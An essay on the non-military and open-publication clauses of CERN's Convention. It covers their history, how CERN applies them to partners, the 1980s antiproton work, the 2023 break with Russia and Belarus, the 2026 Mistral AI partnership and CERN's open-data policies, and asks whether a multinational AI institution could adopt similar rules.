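# CERN's rules against military work and for open publication, and whether an AI institution could keep them

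## What do CERN's two rules say, and why did its founders adopt them?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics on the edge of Geneva. It builds and runs accelerators, which drive protons and other particles to very high energies and collide them so that physicists can study what matter is made of. Twelve European states founded it under a Convention of 1 July 1953, which took effect on 29 September 1954. By its seventieth anniversary it had 24 member states, according to the Swiss government's *Heads of state and government celebrate 70 years of CERN in Geneva* (2024). Article II of the Convention bars CERN from military work (the non-military rule) and requires it to make its results public (the publication rule).

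People who want governments to develop advanced AI together often take CERN as their model. "CERN for AI" is a loose label for various proposed AI research institutions that would be publicly funded and run by several countries. In a blog post on how CERN came about, Seifert credits the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, with working out in practical detail how one could function, and defends the idea against the complaint that its backers lack academic credentials. Seifert's lesson from CERN is mostly about persistence and good contacts. The two rules raise a different problem. Advanced AI has military value, and some findings about it would be dangerous to release, so an AI institution modeled on CERN might be unable to adopt Article II.

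### The sentence in Article II

Both rules are in one sentence of Article II, paragraph 1 of CERN's Convention. The first half says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The second half requires CERN's results, from experiments and theory alike, to be "published or otherwise made generally available". According to the preceding sentence, CERN exists so that European states can work together on nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and on closely related studies. This is the wording in force, as printed in *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske organizacije za jedrske raziskave* (2025), Slovenia's law ratifying the Convention, published in its official gazette, Uradni list. The sentence containing the two rules is identical in the 1953 English text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment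 of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960).

The French text differs a little from the English. In La Documentation française's *Convention pour l'établissement d'une organisation européenne pour la recherche nucléaire* (1954), the Organization "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires" (abstains from any activity for military ends). The treaty makes both texts equally authoritative. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) collects essays in defence of keeping public research civilian, and in the one on CERN the physicist John Ellis calls the French perhaps the clearer version. It is probably also easier to apply, because it depends on the purpose of CERN's own activity. The English "no concern with" is vaguer and arguably reaches further, because one could hold that a laboratory has a concern with weapons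 work merely because it shares a project with people who do it. But "military requirements" sounds like procurement language, as though the drafters had in mind work ordered by an army.

Both the French and English versions of Article II would forbid CERN to measure something for a missile programme at a defence ministry's request. If CERN designed an accelerator magnet together with an institute that also builds missiles, the French version would seem to allow it and the English might not. The publication rule guarantees that every army can read what CERN finds. If an army copied a detector design from a CERN paper years later, neither version would cover the case, because CERN would have done nothing for a military requirement or a military end. Article II doesn't cover what outsiders eventually do with a result (its end use), though CERN tries to address this through separate agreements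 with its partners.

The second rule makes no exception for secrecy, danger or commercial value. It also sets no deadline, and "otherwise made generally available" does not specify how results must be released. CERN interpreted the phrase generously early on. Kowarski (1961), *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, is a history that one of the founders wrote as a CERN report. The notice at the front gives up any claim to patentable inventions the report might describe and offers them free to laboratories and manufacturers, but keeps the copyright in the report.

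### Whom the rules bind

Both obligations fall only on "the Organization", which means CERN. The member states did not promise to keep their own physicists away from weapons or to publish anything. Article III, paragraph 6, requires them to facilitate the exchange of people and of relevant scientific and technical information for CERN's purposes. Under sub-paragraph (b), however, a state need not communicate any information in its possession where it "considers that such communication would be contrary to the interests of its security". (In the 1953 numbering this is paragraph 4(b).) Each state decides this for itself and need not persuade the other members. CERN has no matching right to withhold its own results, even if a member would like it to.

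Under Article VI, paragraph 4, the Director-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any authority outside CERN, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. Visiting scientists are not staff, and they far outnumber the staff. Ellis counts some 12,000 external researchers from over 100 countries. For these visitors, Article VI, paragraph 3, provides only that they are subject to the Director-General's authority and to any general conditions approved by the Council, the body of member-state delegates that governs CERN.

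Donations could also give a military influence over CERN. Article VII, paragraph 6 (paragraph 5 in 1953), allows the Director-General to accept gifts and legacies as long as they carry no conditions inconsistent with CERN's purposes. This seems to allow a defence ministry to donate, but not to demand secrecy or a first look at the data in return.

Removing the rules would be very hard. Article X requires every member state to accept an amendment in writing, so a single refusal blocks it. The preamble to CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) records that the Council recommended amendments in December 1967 to make room for a second laboratory and new machines, and that these came into force on 17 January 1971, more than three years later. They renumbered several paragraphs but did not change the sentence containing the two rules. A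 two-thirds majority of the member states can still add a research programme, but the amended text requires it to fall within the activities listed in Article II, paragraph 2, which do not include weapons research.

The Convention provides few ways to enforce these rules. None of its twenty articles sets up inspectors or names a penalty for breaching Article II. Member states that disagree about the Convention's meaning can take the dispute to the Council and, if that fails, to the International Court of Justice (Article XI), but a scientist or a member of the public cannot. The Council can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, but this does little to enforce Article II, whose obligations fall on CERN itself. In practice, the rules have depended on the members' willingness to keep them, which goes back to why people wanted them in the first place.

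### What physicists had learned about secrecy

Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who ran the provisional CERN as its secretary-general from 1952 to 1954, had been a member of Enrico Fermi's group in Rome and had worked on nuclear fission. By 1941, according to CERN Courier's *Edoardo Amaldi* (2008), he and his colleagues suspected that their fission work could get them recruited for war research, and they switched to experiments on the scattering of neutrons and protons. In 1946 he visited the United States, where Fermi offered him a chair in Chicago. Amaldi found that results and whole topics in what he considered his own field were restricted, and that past a certain point he could not talk freely about nuclear physics even with Fermi. This troubled him ethically, and he thought it was bad for physics. From then on he believed that scientists should plan real collaboration free of military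 control.

Amaldi still held this view in 1958, when he began campaigning for a European space organisation and wrote to a friend that it must be "neither military nor linked to any military organisation". His son Ugo quotes the letter in CERN Courier's *Edoardo Amaldi and the birth of Big Science* (2025). Amaldi worked for disarmament for decades, but he was not a strict pacifist. He later admitted that, if he had faced the choice during the war, he would have used his skills to help the side he thought right. He objected most consistently to armies controlling science that was meant to be collaborative.

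Some physicists in Switzerland had a more practical version of the same worry. *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* (Strasser, 2009) draws on the minutes of their October 1951 meeting in Lucerne. They feared that if the larger states brought military interests into the laboratory, governments might never agree to build it. If governments did build it, they feared, physicists would lose their say over its scientific aims and could no longer share results freely. They did not want another laboratory like the American national laboratories. The president of the Swiss physical society insisted that the project "carefully avoid any military aspect". The fear was reasonable, since several European countries, including Switzerland, had atomic bomb programmes at the time and often kept the line between civilian and military research blurred.

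### What the United States stood to gain

Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate at Columbia University, did much to start CERN, although the United States never became a member. In June 1950, with the State Department's authorisation, he moved a resolution in favour of regional research laboratories in Europe at the Florence general conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The historian John Krige, writing in Physics Today (2004), sets the move in the context of early Cold War foreign policy.

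President Truman had recently announced his backing for the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the bomb's loudest advocate among physicists, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. If Americans were going back to the weapons laboratories, the United States would benefit from having Europeans do unclassified basic research in high-energy physics that Americans could read. In 1952 Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, told a government commission that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin had all reached their finished form in the United States, based on foreign discoveries to which Americans had ready access.

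Krige adds two further motives. At an open laboratory, American visitors could gather informal intelligence by learning in ordinary conversation how good their colleagues from other countries were. The second motive concerned West Germany, where an Allied law had banned applied nuclear physics and reactor construction since 1946. Washington now wanted to bring German science back into the Western community without risking rearmament. A shared European laboratory could include German physicists while limiting them to non-military research.

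All this fits poorly with the idea that the publication rule kept CERN's physics from military use, because open European physics suited the country best placed to turn it into weapons. Krige's case has limits as an explanation of Article II. It accounts for Washington's goodwill towards a laboratory of this type, but it doesn't show that any American helped draft the article. In *CERN's early history revisited*, Krige says he aims to place CERN within the American agenda for postwar Europe, not to assign credit.

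### Swiss neutrality and the Geneva vote

The document that most closely matches the two rules is the set of instructions the Swiss government wrote on 27 November 1951 for its delegation to the UNESCO conference that would launch the project. The instructions set one non-negotiable condition: the organisation had to be open to all European nations, including those of Eastern Europe, its activities could not be secret in any way, and it had to pursue only scientific and civilian goals. Strasser notes that this condition followed the physicists' own concerns very closely.

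The Swiss government was concerned about neutrality. Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations and joined only those international bodies that its foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, could describe as "technical". A nuclear laboratory serving the Western bloc would have broken that policy, and Petitpierre was ready to give up hosting CERN rather than break it. The government objected to military research carried out with other countries, but not to a Swiss bomb project.

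Albert Picot, a Geneva politician on the delegation, made the argument that connects the two rules. He wanted the negotiations to stay under UNESCO because it was "a glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets. He later told the Swiss parliament that states build atomic bombs in extremely secret places, and that CERN would not be such a place. If weapons work needs secrecy, a laboratory that publishes everything will find such work very hard to do, and outsiders can check its good faith by reading its papers instead of sending inspectors. But publication guards only against hidden work inside the laboratory, and doesn't prevent an army from using the published results.

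The Swiss got the non-military rule and the publication rule in full, but universal membership, including Eastern Europe, only in theory. By Kowarski's account, no Eastern European government had replied to the invitation to the December 1951 conference. The British then proposed to exclude the Eastern countries and let in the Commonwealth and the United States. In the end any state could apply, but any member could veto its admission, because Article III, paragraph 2 of the Convention requires unanimity. Strasser quotes Krige's verdict that this "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity". The Swiss were in a strong position to insist, since Geneva was the chosen site and, under Article XVIII, the Convention could not take effect until Switzerland had ratified it.

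Geneva's Communist Party forced a popular vote on the laboratory, arguing that it would do military research for the United States under cover of Swiss neutrality and make the city a target in the next war. Some conservatives also objected. William Rappard, a lifelong internationalist who had helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva, asked whether Hitler's Germany would have respected Swiss territory if Switzerland had hosted such an institute as the Third Reich's partner. Academics and canton officials toured the communal halls to answer these objections.

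Geneva voted on 28 June 1953. CERN's *Where to build?* reports 16,539 votes to 7,332 in the laboratory's favour. Genève internationale's *CERN* reports 16,528 votes for the winning side and describes the vote as the rejection of an initiative against the project. Either count comes to 69 per cent, so Kowarski's "over 70%" is slightly too high.

When the people of Geneva voted on CERN, the campaigners for it were most likely defending rules that the negotiators had already settled. Bern had demanded the rules nineteen months before the vote, CERN's provisional Council was already working on the draft Convention in January and March 1953, and the Convention was ready for signature three days after the vote. *CERN and Switzerland*, from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), reports that the campaigners promised fundamental research without military purpose and open publication of all results,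 and that these arguments entered the Convention "by Swiss demand". The promise gave the campaigners a good answer to the neutrality objection, but how many votes it won is unknown. "Swiss demand" is also too narrow, since Amaldi and most of the other scientists behind the project wanted the same thing.

### A subject without a reactor

The choice of research subject, rather than any of these motives, explains how a dozen governments in the early Cold War could agree to the rules with so little trouble.

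Kowarski writes that atomic energy made governments willing to spend money but also "invited security-mindedness and separatism". The founders therefore chose a field that did not directly infringe what he calls "the taboos on uranium fission", but was close enough to it that success would "exert a beneficial influence on the national pursuits". High-energy physics, the study of mesons and other short-lived particles that appear in violent collisions, was the obvious candidate, and by his account the founders had recognised this by June 1950. He was writing in 1961 with the outcome known, which may make the reasoning look neater than it was, but the treaty and Krige's research both support his main point.

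The laboratory was to avoid having a reactor because reactors produce plutonium, a bomb material, as they sustain a chain reaction in uranium. Strasser says this would have tied the laboratory much more closely to military applications. Rabi also had political reasons for opposing a reactor. His model was Brookhaven, a Long Island laboratory founded by nine American universities, which was developing both a large accelerator and a research reactor. Many Europeans therefore took his resolution as encouragement to build both, but Rabi insisted that they should not. He argued that if the plan included a reactor, each government would look to its own national interest and its private atomic dealings with Washington, and the will to pool resources would collapse. The French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, which would necessarily have excluded West Germany, and Krige takes Rabi to have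 been signalling that the United States would not look favourably on that plan.

The founders wrote their choice into the treaty. Article II, paragraph 3, of the 1953 text sets out a basic programme of two accelerators, a proton synchrotron for energies above ten billion electronvolts and a synchro-cyclotron for about 600 million. Anything beyond the basic programme needed the approval of two thirds of the members. This list probably did more to keep CERN civilian than the sentence about military requirements, because it included very little that an army would want.

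The two rules required the members to give up almost nothing, because they kept their fission research at home. Britain had its atomic research establishment at Harwell and France its Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, and no government lost a weapon or a secret when physicists in Geneva published a paper on mesons. The exception in Article III let members keep any sensitive knowledge they did have. The lack of an exception for dangerous results therefore looks less bold, since the drafters had left the dangerous subject, fission, outside the laboratory and did not need one.

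The choice did not look as safe then as it does now. Krige points out that in the late 1940s high-energy physics was not yet distinct from nuclear research, and any mention of physics brought bombs and state secrets to mind. The Genevan communists were wrong about CERN, but their suspicion was understandable. The founders also did not want knowledge that was useless to their governments. Kowarski's remark about national pursuits implies that they expected CERN to strengthen nuclear science in its member states, some of which had bomb programmes. The non-military rule allowed for that because it covers only CERN's own work.

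### Dual use, frontier models and weights

Knowledge or technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military ends, though many writers stretch the term to cover harmful ends of any kind. Fission is the textbook case, since the same research leads to power stations and to bombs. Rockets are another, and Strasser observes that the launcher that put Sputnik into orbit in 1957 was also the Soviet Union's first nuclear ballistic missile. Strasser also notes that when Amaldi and the French physicist Pierre Auger tried to repeat CERN's success in space, the tension between civilian and military aims left Europe in 1962 with two organisations, one for research and one for launchers. People use "dual-use" for two kinds of research that Article II treats differently. A European Commission white paper of January 2024, which Altmann and colleagues criticise, promotes research with both civil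 and military *objectives*. CERN's rule would forbid that, but not research with a purely civilian objective whose results turn out to have military uses.

In AI, the dual-use object is usually a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The same one may write software, translate a contract or help plan an experiment. It consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust until the model performs well, a process called training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, a practice known as open weights, as the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek did. Once other people have copies, the developers cannot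 recall them. CERN's typical results are harder to put to use, since someone who reads a paper on the mass of a particle learns a number but would need an accelerator and a few thousand colleagues to take it much further, while someone who downloads a frontier model's weights already has a working model.

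## How does CERN apply its non-military rule?

CERN has no inspectors, so it applies the non-military rule mainly by choosing its partners and making them sign commitments. In his essay for the collection by Altmann and colleagues, John Ellis writes that, to his knowledge, CERN has always applied the rule strictly, even refusing to collaborate with institutions that do military research. In his own examples, CERN is somewhat less strict. Ellis is also writing as an advocate, since part of the essay urges DESY, a laboratory in Hamburg, to stay civilian.

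### What CERN's partners promise

Most of the outside scientists who work on CERN's experiments come from institutes in its member states. Ellis counts these states' acceptance of CERN's abstention from military work as a safeguard, but it is a weak one, because the states accepted a limit on CERN and not on themselves. Some national funders take on more responsibility. According to another part of the collection, Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council, which pays for British research at CERN, must ensure that the scientists it funds respect the Convention.

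CERN's cooperation agreements with non-member countries go further than its Convention. The partners agree to use the results of the cooperation only for non-military purposes, while Article II of the Convention does not restrict how results are used. A non-member can therefore promise more about its own conduct than a founding member such as France did in the Convention.

Ellis says the memoranda of understanding for individual experiments contain similar wording about non-military use. So do the memoranda for developing new accelerators, he says, including the Future Circular Collider, the very large machine that CERN hopes to build next. When an institute in a member state joins an experiment, it therefore accepts a limit that its government never accepted.

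These promises do not bind companies and governments that use CERN's public results without signing anything. The clauses probably matter most as grounds for ending a collaboration if CERN discovers that a partner has used joint work for military purposes.

CERN relies on its Code of Conduct to apply the rule to individual scientists. Researchers working at the laboratory count as members of its personnel, and CERN expects them to act in keeping with its peaceful mission. Ellis admits that it is difficult to monitor or control whether every outside scientist does so. A physicist might calibrate a detector in Geneva and later use the same statistical methods to advise a defence ministry at home, and CERN would probably never find out. It isn't clear that this would break any promise, since the physicist's skill is not a result of the cooperation.

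### Lasers, missiles and fences

Ellis tells two stories of CERN turning away potential partners, without giving names. In the first, he and a Director-General visited a research group abroad to expand collaboration. The talks began well, but Ellis left the room for a few minutes and returned to a chilly atmosphere, and the meeting soon ended. He later learned that the hosts had revealed they worked on military laser systems. In the second, an institute approached CERN about working together, but CERN ended the discussion after background checks showed that the institute worked on ballistic missiles.

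Nobody can check these stories without the names, but they seem believable, and they suggest that CERN depends heavily on what it happens to learn. Its checks caught the missile institute, but the laser group revealed its military links in conversation, after a Director-General had already travelled to meet it.

CERN works with some establishments, in member states and elsewhere, where part of the staff does military research. Ellis says that fences across these campuses separate the military groups from their civilian colleagues, and that only the civilians may collaborate with CERN. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, is divided in this way, though Ellis doesn't name it. In the same collection, Altmann and colleagues note that a separate CEA directorate handles research on nuclear weapons and their maintenance.

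In practice, CERN asks whether it can keep the military part of an institute out of the joint work, so an institute with a weapons programme can still qualify. A fence between the two parts is good evidence of separation because anyone can see it and it controls who enters which building, but it doesn't limit what people know. Colleagues on the two sides may have trained together, and they may share a director, a budget and a canteen. This matters less than it might in particle physics, because a civilian group that measures the decay of a short-lived particle can tell a weapons group little that it couldn't read in a journal.

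Ellis thinks CERN's insistence on open-access publication of all its research is also a significant obstacle to working with institutes that do dual-use or military research. This is a modern version of Picot's "glass house" argument, and it has the same limit, because openness deters only partners who need secrecy.

### The antiproton experiments of the 1980s

In the mid-1980s armies took an interest in antiprotons, and CERN had the only system of machines in the world that could accumulate them and slow them down enough for close study. An antiproton is the antimatter counterpart of a proton, with the same mass and the opposite electric charge. When the two meet, they destroy each other and release far more energy for their mass than any nuclear reaction does. On the night of 17 July 1986, researchers at CERN caught antiprotons in an electromagnetic trap for the first time and held them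 for about ten minutes.

Gsponer and Hurni, two physicists at an independent institute in Geneva, asked whether trapping antiprotons was fundamental or military research. In *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)*, an expanded version of an article they first published in 1986, they point out that the US Air Force sponsored the American scientist who led the successful team. They also note that a second American team, which hoped to trap many more antiprotons within months, came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

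Gsponer and Hurni's more serious evidence is a study of possible military uses of antimatter, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began for the US Air Force in 1983. RAND published a version in 1985. By Gsponer and Hurni's account, it concluded that the United States would not need its own production plant in the near future, as long as scientists could bottle antiprotons in Europe and bring them home. If that is a fair summary, a military planner was counting on CERN for antiprotons.

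Gsponer and Hurni also emphasize a conference in Madrid that summer, which included a session on the energy uses of antimatter. The American scientists from the weapons laboratories withdrew ten days before it began and gave no convincing explanation. Gsponer and Hurni infer that the US government had stopped them from attending because it had come to see the subject as militarily sensitive. They may be right, but the withdrawal is weak evidence. Gsponer and Hurni also had a stake in the question, since they were going to Madrid to argue that the only realistic uses of this energy were military.

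The best defence of CERN is what the experiments measured. The team that trapped the antiprotons wanted to compare the masses of the antiproton and the proton to better than one part in a billion, which tests a basic prediction of physics and has no military use. The Los Alamos team had the same aim among others, and its official reason for coming was fundamental research. Air Force funding alone is weak evidence of a military purpose, because the American armed forces have paid for a great deal of ordinary university physics. The money also supported a visiting scientist's research, not a service from CERN.

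Gsponer and Hurni end without saying whether CERN had broken its Convention. They quote Article II and then illustrate how CERN's managers read it with remarks made in October 1985 by Carlo Rubbia, a Nobel laureate who later became CERN's Director-General. Rubbia described how much energy antimatter could store and suggested it might be useful in spaceflight. He calculated that a milligram would be enough for a return trip to Mars. The fortieth anniversary of the French atomic energy commission was an odd place to say this, but he was describing a civilian use, and a very remote one. At the production rate that Gsponer and Hurni give for CERN, about 10⁷ antiprotons a second, making a milligram would take nearly two million years.

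At that rate, CERN's results were far from a weapon. Gsponer and Hurni put the minimum for realistic military use at 10¹³ antiprotons a second, a million times what CERN could make. They argue that in theory there were many ways to raise the rate. That gave armies a reason to follow the research, but it didn't turn CERN's experiments into weapons work.

The French text of Article II, which bars activity for military ends, would probably have permitted all of this, since CERN was slowing down particles so that physicists could weigh them. The English wording, "no concern with", is harder to satisfy. The Air Force had commissioned a study of what it needed to know about antimatter. Some of the answers required experiments with real antiprotons, and a weapons laboratory had a team in Geneva preparing such experiments. If CERN's managers knew this, it is hard to argue that CERN had no concern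 with a military requirement, even though there were also good civilian reasons for the measurements.

The Los Alamos team's presence at CERN is also hard to reconcile with Ellis's claim that CERN applies the rule strictly. CERN may have satisfied itself that the team's work was civilian, but neither Ellis nor Gsponer and Hurni describe any such check. One clear way for CERN to keep the Air Force at a distance was to refuse to let antiprotons leave the site, since the publication rule obliges it to share results but not material. Gsponer and Hurni predicted that the Americans could take bottled antiprotons back to Los Alamos, but did not report that this had happened.

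### Russia, Belarus and Dubna

CERN's most drastic recent decision about partners was to end its cooperation with Russia and Belarus, which had little to do with weapons research. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN suspended its collaborations with Russian and Belarusian institutes. In December 2023 its Council decided to let its cooperation agreements with both countries expire in 2024. By the end of that year, scientists from those institutes could no longer take part.

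CERN had worked with Soviet physicists since the 1950s, and Russian institutes had put money, equipment and decades of work into its experiments. In *A Science4Peace initiative* (2024), a protest by physicists that Ellis also signed, Ali, Barone and colleagues mention that part of one large detector contains brass from melted-down Russian navy shells. They complain that the decision cut people off from data and equipment they jointly owned. In February 2023, before the decision, the collaborations running the main experiments had already stopped printing the affiliations of authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes.

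Ellis says that when CERN applies the non-military rule, it looks at what an institute works on and, if the work is mixed, whether a fence separates the military part. The Council instead sorted institutes by country. A Russian university group with no military work lost its place along with the other Russian groups, while an institute in a member state with a weapons programme behind a fence kept its place. The timing also suggests that the Council was not applying the rule. The Russian government's conduct changed in February 2022, but any Russian institutes doing military research had presumably been doing it before then, when CERN was willing to work with them.

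CERN did not cancel its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, a town north of Moscow. The institute is on Russian soil but, like CERN, it is an international organisation, and this legal status seems to be why CERN treated it differently from other partners. Altmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that the cooperation was continuing under restrictive conditions. The institute also has a peace clause, which allows its results to be used only for peaceful purposes. That clause could have justified the different treatment, but the Council had ended agreements with other partners who, if Ellis is right about the standard terms, had also promised non-military use.

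A defender of the Council could reply that a promise of non-military use is only as reliable as the state that makes it. CERN cannot inspect its partners, and a government fighting a large war has every reason to use its physicists and their equipment for the war. These are reasonable grounds for suspecting institutes under state control, and Ali and colleagues concede that the heads of some Russian organisations had spoken in favour of the war. But they don't explain why the Council didn't try to separate such institutes from the rest, or why the experiments removed affiliations from the author lists, since doing so didn't keep knowledge from anyone.

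The decision was therefore a political sanction, although CERN was entitled to impose it. Article II does not oblige CERN to work with every country that renounces military use, and the Council may let an agreement lapse for reasons of foreign policy. When CERN excluded Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, it was carrying out a mandatory decision of the UN Security Council, but it had no such mandate in 2023. Ali and colleagues add that other large projects, including the fusion reactor ITER and the X-ray laser European XFEL in Germany, kept cooperating with Russia, so the war did not force CERN to stop.

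The Convention separates the refusal of military work from the choice of who may take part, but the critics combine the two when they blame the Council for breaking with the tradition of "science for peace". Ellis credits CERN's refusal of military work with letting it host teams from India and Pakistan, from Iran and the United States, and until recently from Russia and Ukraine. The refusal probably helped, because no government had to worry that its scientists were arming a rival, but member states still decided who could come, as they had in the 1950s.

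### AI at CERN and the agreement with Mistral

CERN has extended its non-military rule to AI, which it now uses in much of its work, from analysing collisions to drafting documents. The last of the nine principles in its *General principles for the use of AI at CERN* is that "Any use of AI at CERN must be for non-military purposes only." "Use" here includes developing and deploying AI. The principles bind CERN, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities.

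This principle is broader than Article II in one respect, because it applies to individuals, including people who log in from another continent. Someone who trained a targeting system on CERN's computers would clearly break it. The principle would not apply if the same person used CERN's published software to train the system on a computer elsewhere, because that would not be a use of AI at CERN. The principles include no penalty and no procedure for checking compliance, so here too CERN relies largely on the good faith of people it cannot monitor.

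The longer document behind the principles, the *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence at CERN*, covers 2026 to 2030 and sets no military limit of its own. In it, CERN aims for AI that fits its reputation as "a neutral scientific organisation", but also favours partnerships that strengthen the competitiveness and technological sovereignty of its member states. These aims can conflict, because a European company that sells technological independence to governments is likely to sell to defence ministries too.

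Mistral, a French developer of large AI models, is such a company. On 15 October 2026, CERN (2026) announced that it and Mistral had signed a statement of intent to form a long-term partnership. They want to build a Large Physics Model, a single AI model trained on simulations of billions of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. Physicists now use a chain of specialised programs to work out from detector signals which particles came out of a collision. The new model would learn the whole chain, and it could also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. Reuters (2026), in *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics*, reported that neither side gave a timeline or a budget.

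Mistral's defence work is extensive and public. In February 2025, Helsing, a German company whose strike drones Ukraine uses, announced that it would develop AI systems for European defence with Mistral (Helsing, 2025). The systems would help military platforms interpret their surroundings and communicate with their operators. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said its models were "instrumental in developing a new generation of defence systems".

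Soon after, the French defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with Mistral with a view to a strategic partnership, according to the Ministère des Armées. A three-year framework agreement followed, and the ministry gave formal notice of it on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement gives the armed forces and public bodies attached to the ministry access to Mistral's models, software and services. One of those bodies is the CEA, whose military directorate looks after French nuclear weapons.

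By the spring of 2026 Mistral's military work went well beyond selling licences. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, automation and embedded systems, and help in preparing key French defence products for manufacture. In May Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral that covers both military and civil aircraft (Airbus, 2026). On 14 October, the day before CERN's announcement, La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that France had failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme involving Mistral and the arms manufacturers Thales and Safran.

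Ellis's account suggests that if Mistral were a physics institute, CERN would have either broken off the talks or asked for evidence that its civilian and military work were separate. CERN's announcement describes no separation between Mistral's physics team and its defence teams, and it mentions neither the non-military rule nor Mistral's military customers. CERN can easily defend being only a customer, because buying an office assistant from a company that also supplies an army does not make CERN's use of it military, any more than buying the same brand of lorry as the army would. But a long-term partnership to develop new models is closer to the research collaborations that Ellis describes.

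The project itself seems to comply with the rule. A model that reconstructs proton collisions serves physics, so the French text of Article II and the ninth AI principle both permit it. The model has no obvious military use, but what Mistral's engineers learn while building it could be more useful to an army. They will be teaching a model to recognise objects in large amounts of raw sensor data, and automatic object recognition on board aircraft is one of the uses that Airbus and Mistral are exploring. It is unclear how much would carry over from particle detectors to aircraft cameras.

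The terms of release therefore matter for the non-military rule as well as the publication rule. If CERN publishes the model's weights, the training data and the methods, Mistral's defence teams will get only what every other reader gets, and CERN has always accepted that its readers include militaries. If Mistral keeps part of the work to itself, CERN will have helped a defence supplier gain something its competitors lack. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the capabilities should serve the whole physics community "and be shared", and the announcement describes Mistral as a maker of open-weight models, but it includes no licence and no promise to release the weights.

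The statement of intent with Mistral leaves the detailed terms for later, so CERN can still ask the company to use the joint results only for non-military purposes, as it asks of partners outside the member states. That undertaking would cover the model, but it would be much harder to apply to the engineers' experience, which they could take to a defence project at Mistral the following week. Mistral's products are also spreading among CERN's partner laboratories. Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for particle physics, welcomes the agreement in its notice *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* and says it will soon introduce Mistral's system itself.

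## How much does CERN actually publish?

Whether CERN and Mistral release the weights of their physics model depends partly on how CERN interprets its publication rule. The rule covers the "results" of CERN's experimental and theoretical work but doesn't define the word. For decades it mainly meant papers. CERN has since extended it to data, software and hardware designs, with delays and exceptions that the Convention doesn't mention. Today CERN makes its papers free to read, releases processed collision data years after collecting them, gives away much of its software and withholds nearly all its raw data.

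### Papers

CERN requires its authors to publish all their peer-reviewed primary research articles open access, so that anyone can read them online without paying. The default licence, CC BY 4.0, also lets readers copy, adapt and sell the text if they credit the authors. CERN last revised this policy in May 2021. A decade earlier, its physics department strongly recommended open access but did not require it, according to *Annexes to the Final Report from the Task Force* (Fluckiger, 2012).

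The policy goes further than Article II, since a paper in a journal that only subscribers can read still counts as published. Much of the money for open publication comes through SCOAP3, a consortium in which libraries and research funders pay publishers directly, so that particle physicists pay no fee and readers need no subscription. In a presentation of CERN's policy, Dallmeier-Tiessen (2023) also lists agreements that cover both reading and publishing, and fees for single articles. CERN has a central fund to help with the cost.

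### Collision data

The experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) are collaborations of hundreds of institutes that build and run the detectors. CERN's Open Data Policy (2020) sets out a common approach agreed with the experiments, based on four levels of data.

| Level | Contents | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results | Open-access papers, with supporting data at the time of publication |
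| 2 | Simplified samples for teaching | Selected subsets, on a schedule set by each experiment |
| 3 | Reconstructed data: calibrated records of the particles in each collision | Periodic releases, which should begin within five years of the end of a run |
| 4 | Raw detector signals | Small samples, if the experiment chooses |

According to CERN's slides about the policy (2024), only level 3 required a real change in what the collaborations did. Physicists can do original research with these data, but they have to wait for them. The five years start when a run ends. The LHC's second run lasted from 2015 to 2018, so a release in 2023 would have been on time even though the oldest collisions were eight years old. Experiments may also hold data back while they are still analysing them. The policy promises full datasets only when a collaboration closes, which for the largest experiments may be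 in the 2040s.

The delay is partly there to give the collaborations time to understand and calibrate their data. It also rewards the people who did the work. Slides from CERN (2023) list the collaborations' worries about open data, including that people would analyse the data without helping to run the detectors, the cost of preparing releases, and the risk of spurious claims by outsiders. An AI institution would face the same problem with incentives, since a country that had paid for the computers would probably want its own researchers to use a new model first.

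CERN keeps raw data closed for practical reasons. The volume is enormous, and interpreting it takes specialised software, huge computing resources and close knowledge of the detector. Even members of the collaborations have no general access to it and work instead from reconstructed data, which each experiment produces centrally. Outsiders who use the level 3 data have a milder version of the same difficulty. According to the policy, they will lack the "tacit knowledge" the collaborations have built up over decades.

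CERN attaches almost no conditions to the data it releases. It uses the CC0 waiver, which gives up all copyright, so a weapons laboratory may download the data on the same terms as a school. The policy also requires users to cite the data, but after a waiver this is probably more a scientific norm than a legal obligation.

### Software and hardware

CERN gave software away long before it had a policy on doing so. The best-known early example was the CERN Program Library, a collection of routines that physicists used widely in the 1970s and 1980s. A policy paper submitted to CERN's Finance Committee in 2005 advised against the GNU General Public License (GPL), under which anyone who distributes a modified version of a program must share the source code on the same terms. By Fluckiger's account, staff never received the fuller explanation promised in the paper, and several major CERN packages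 were released under the GPL anyway.

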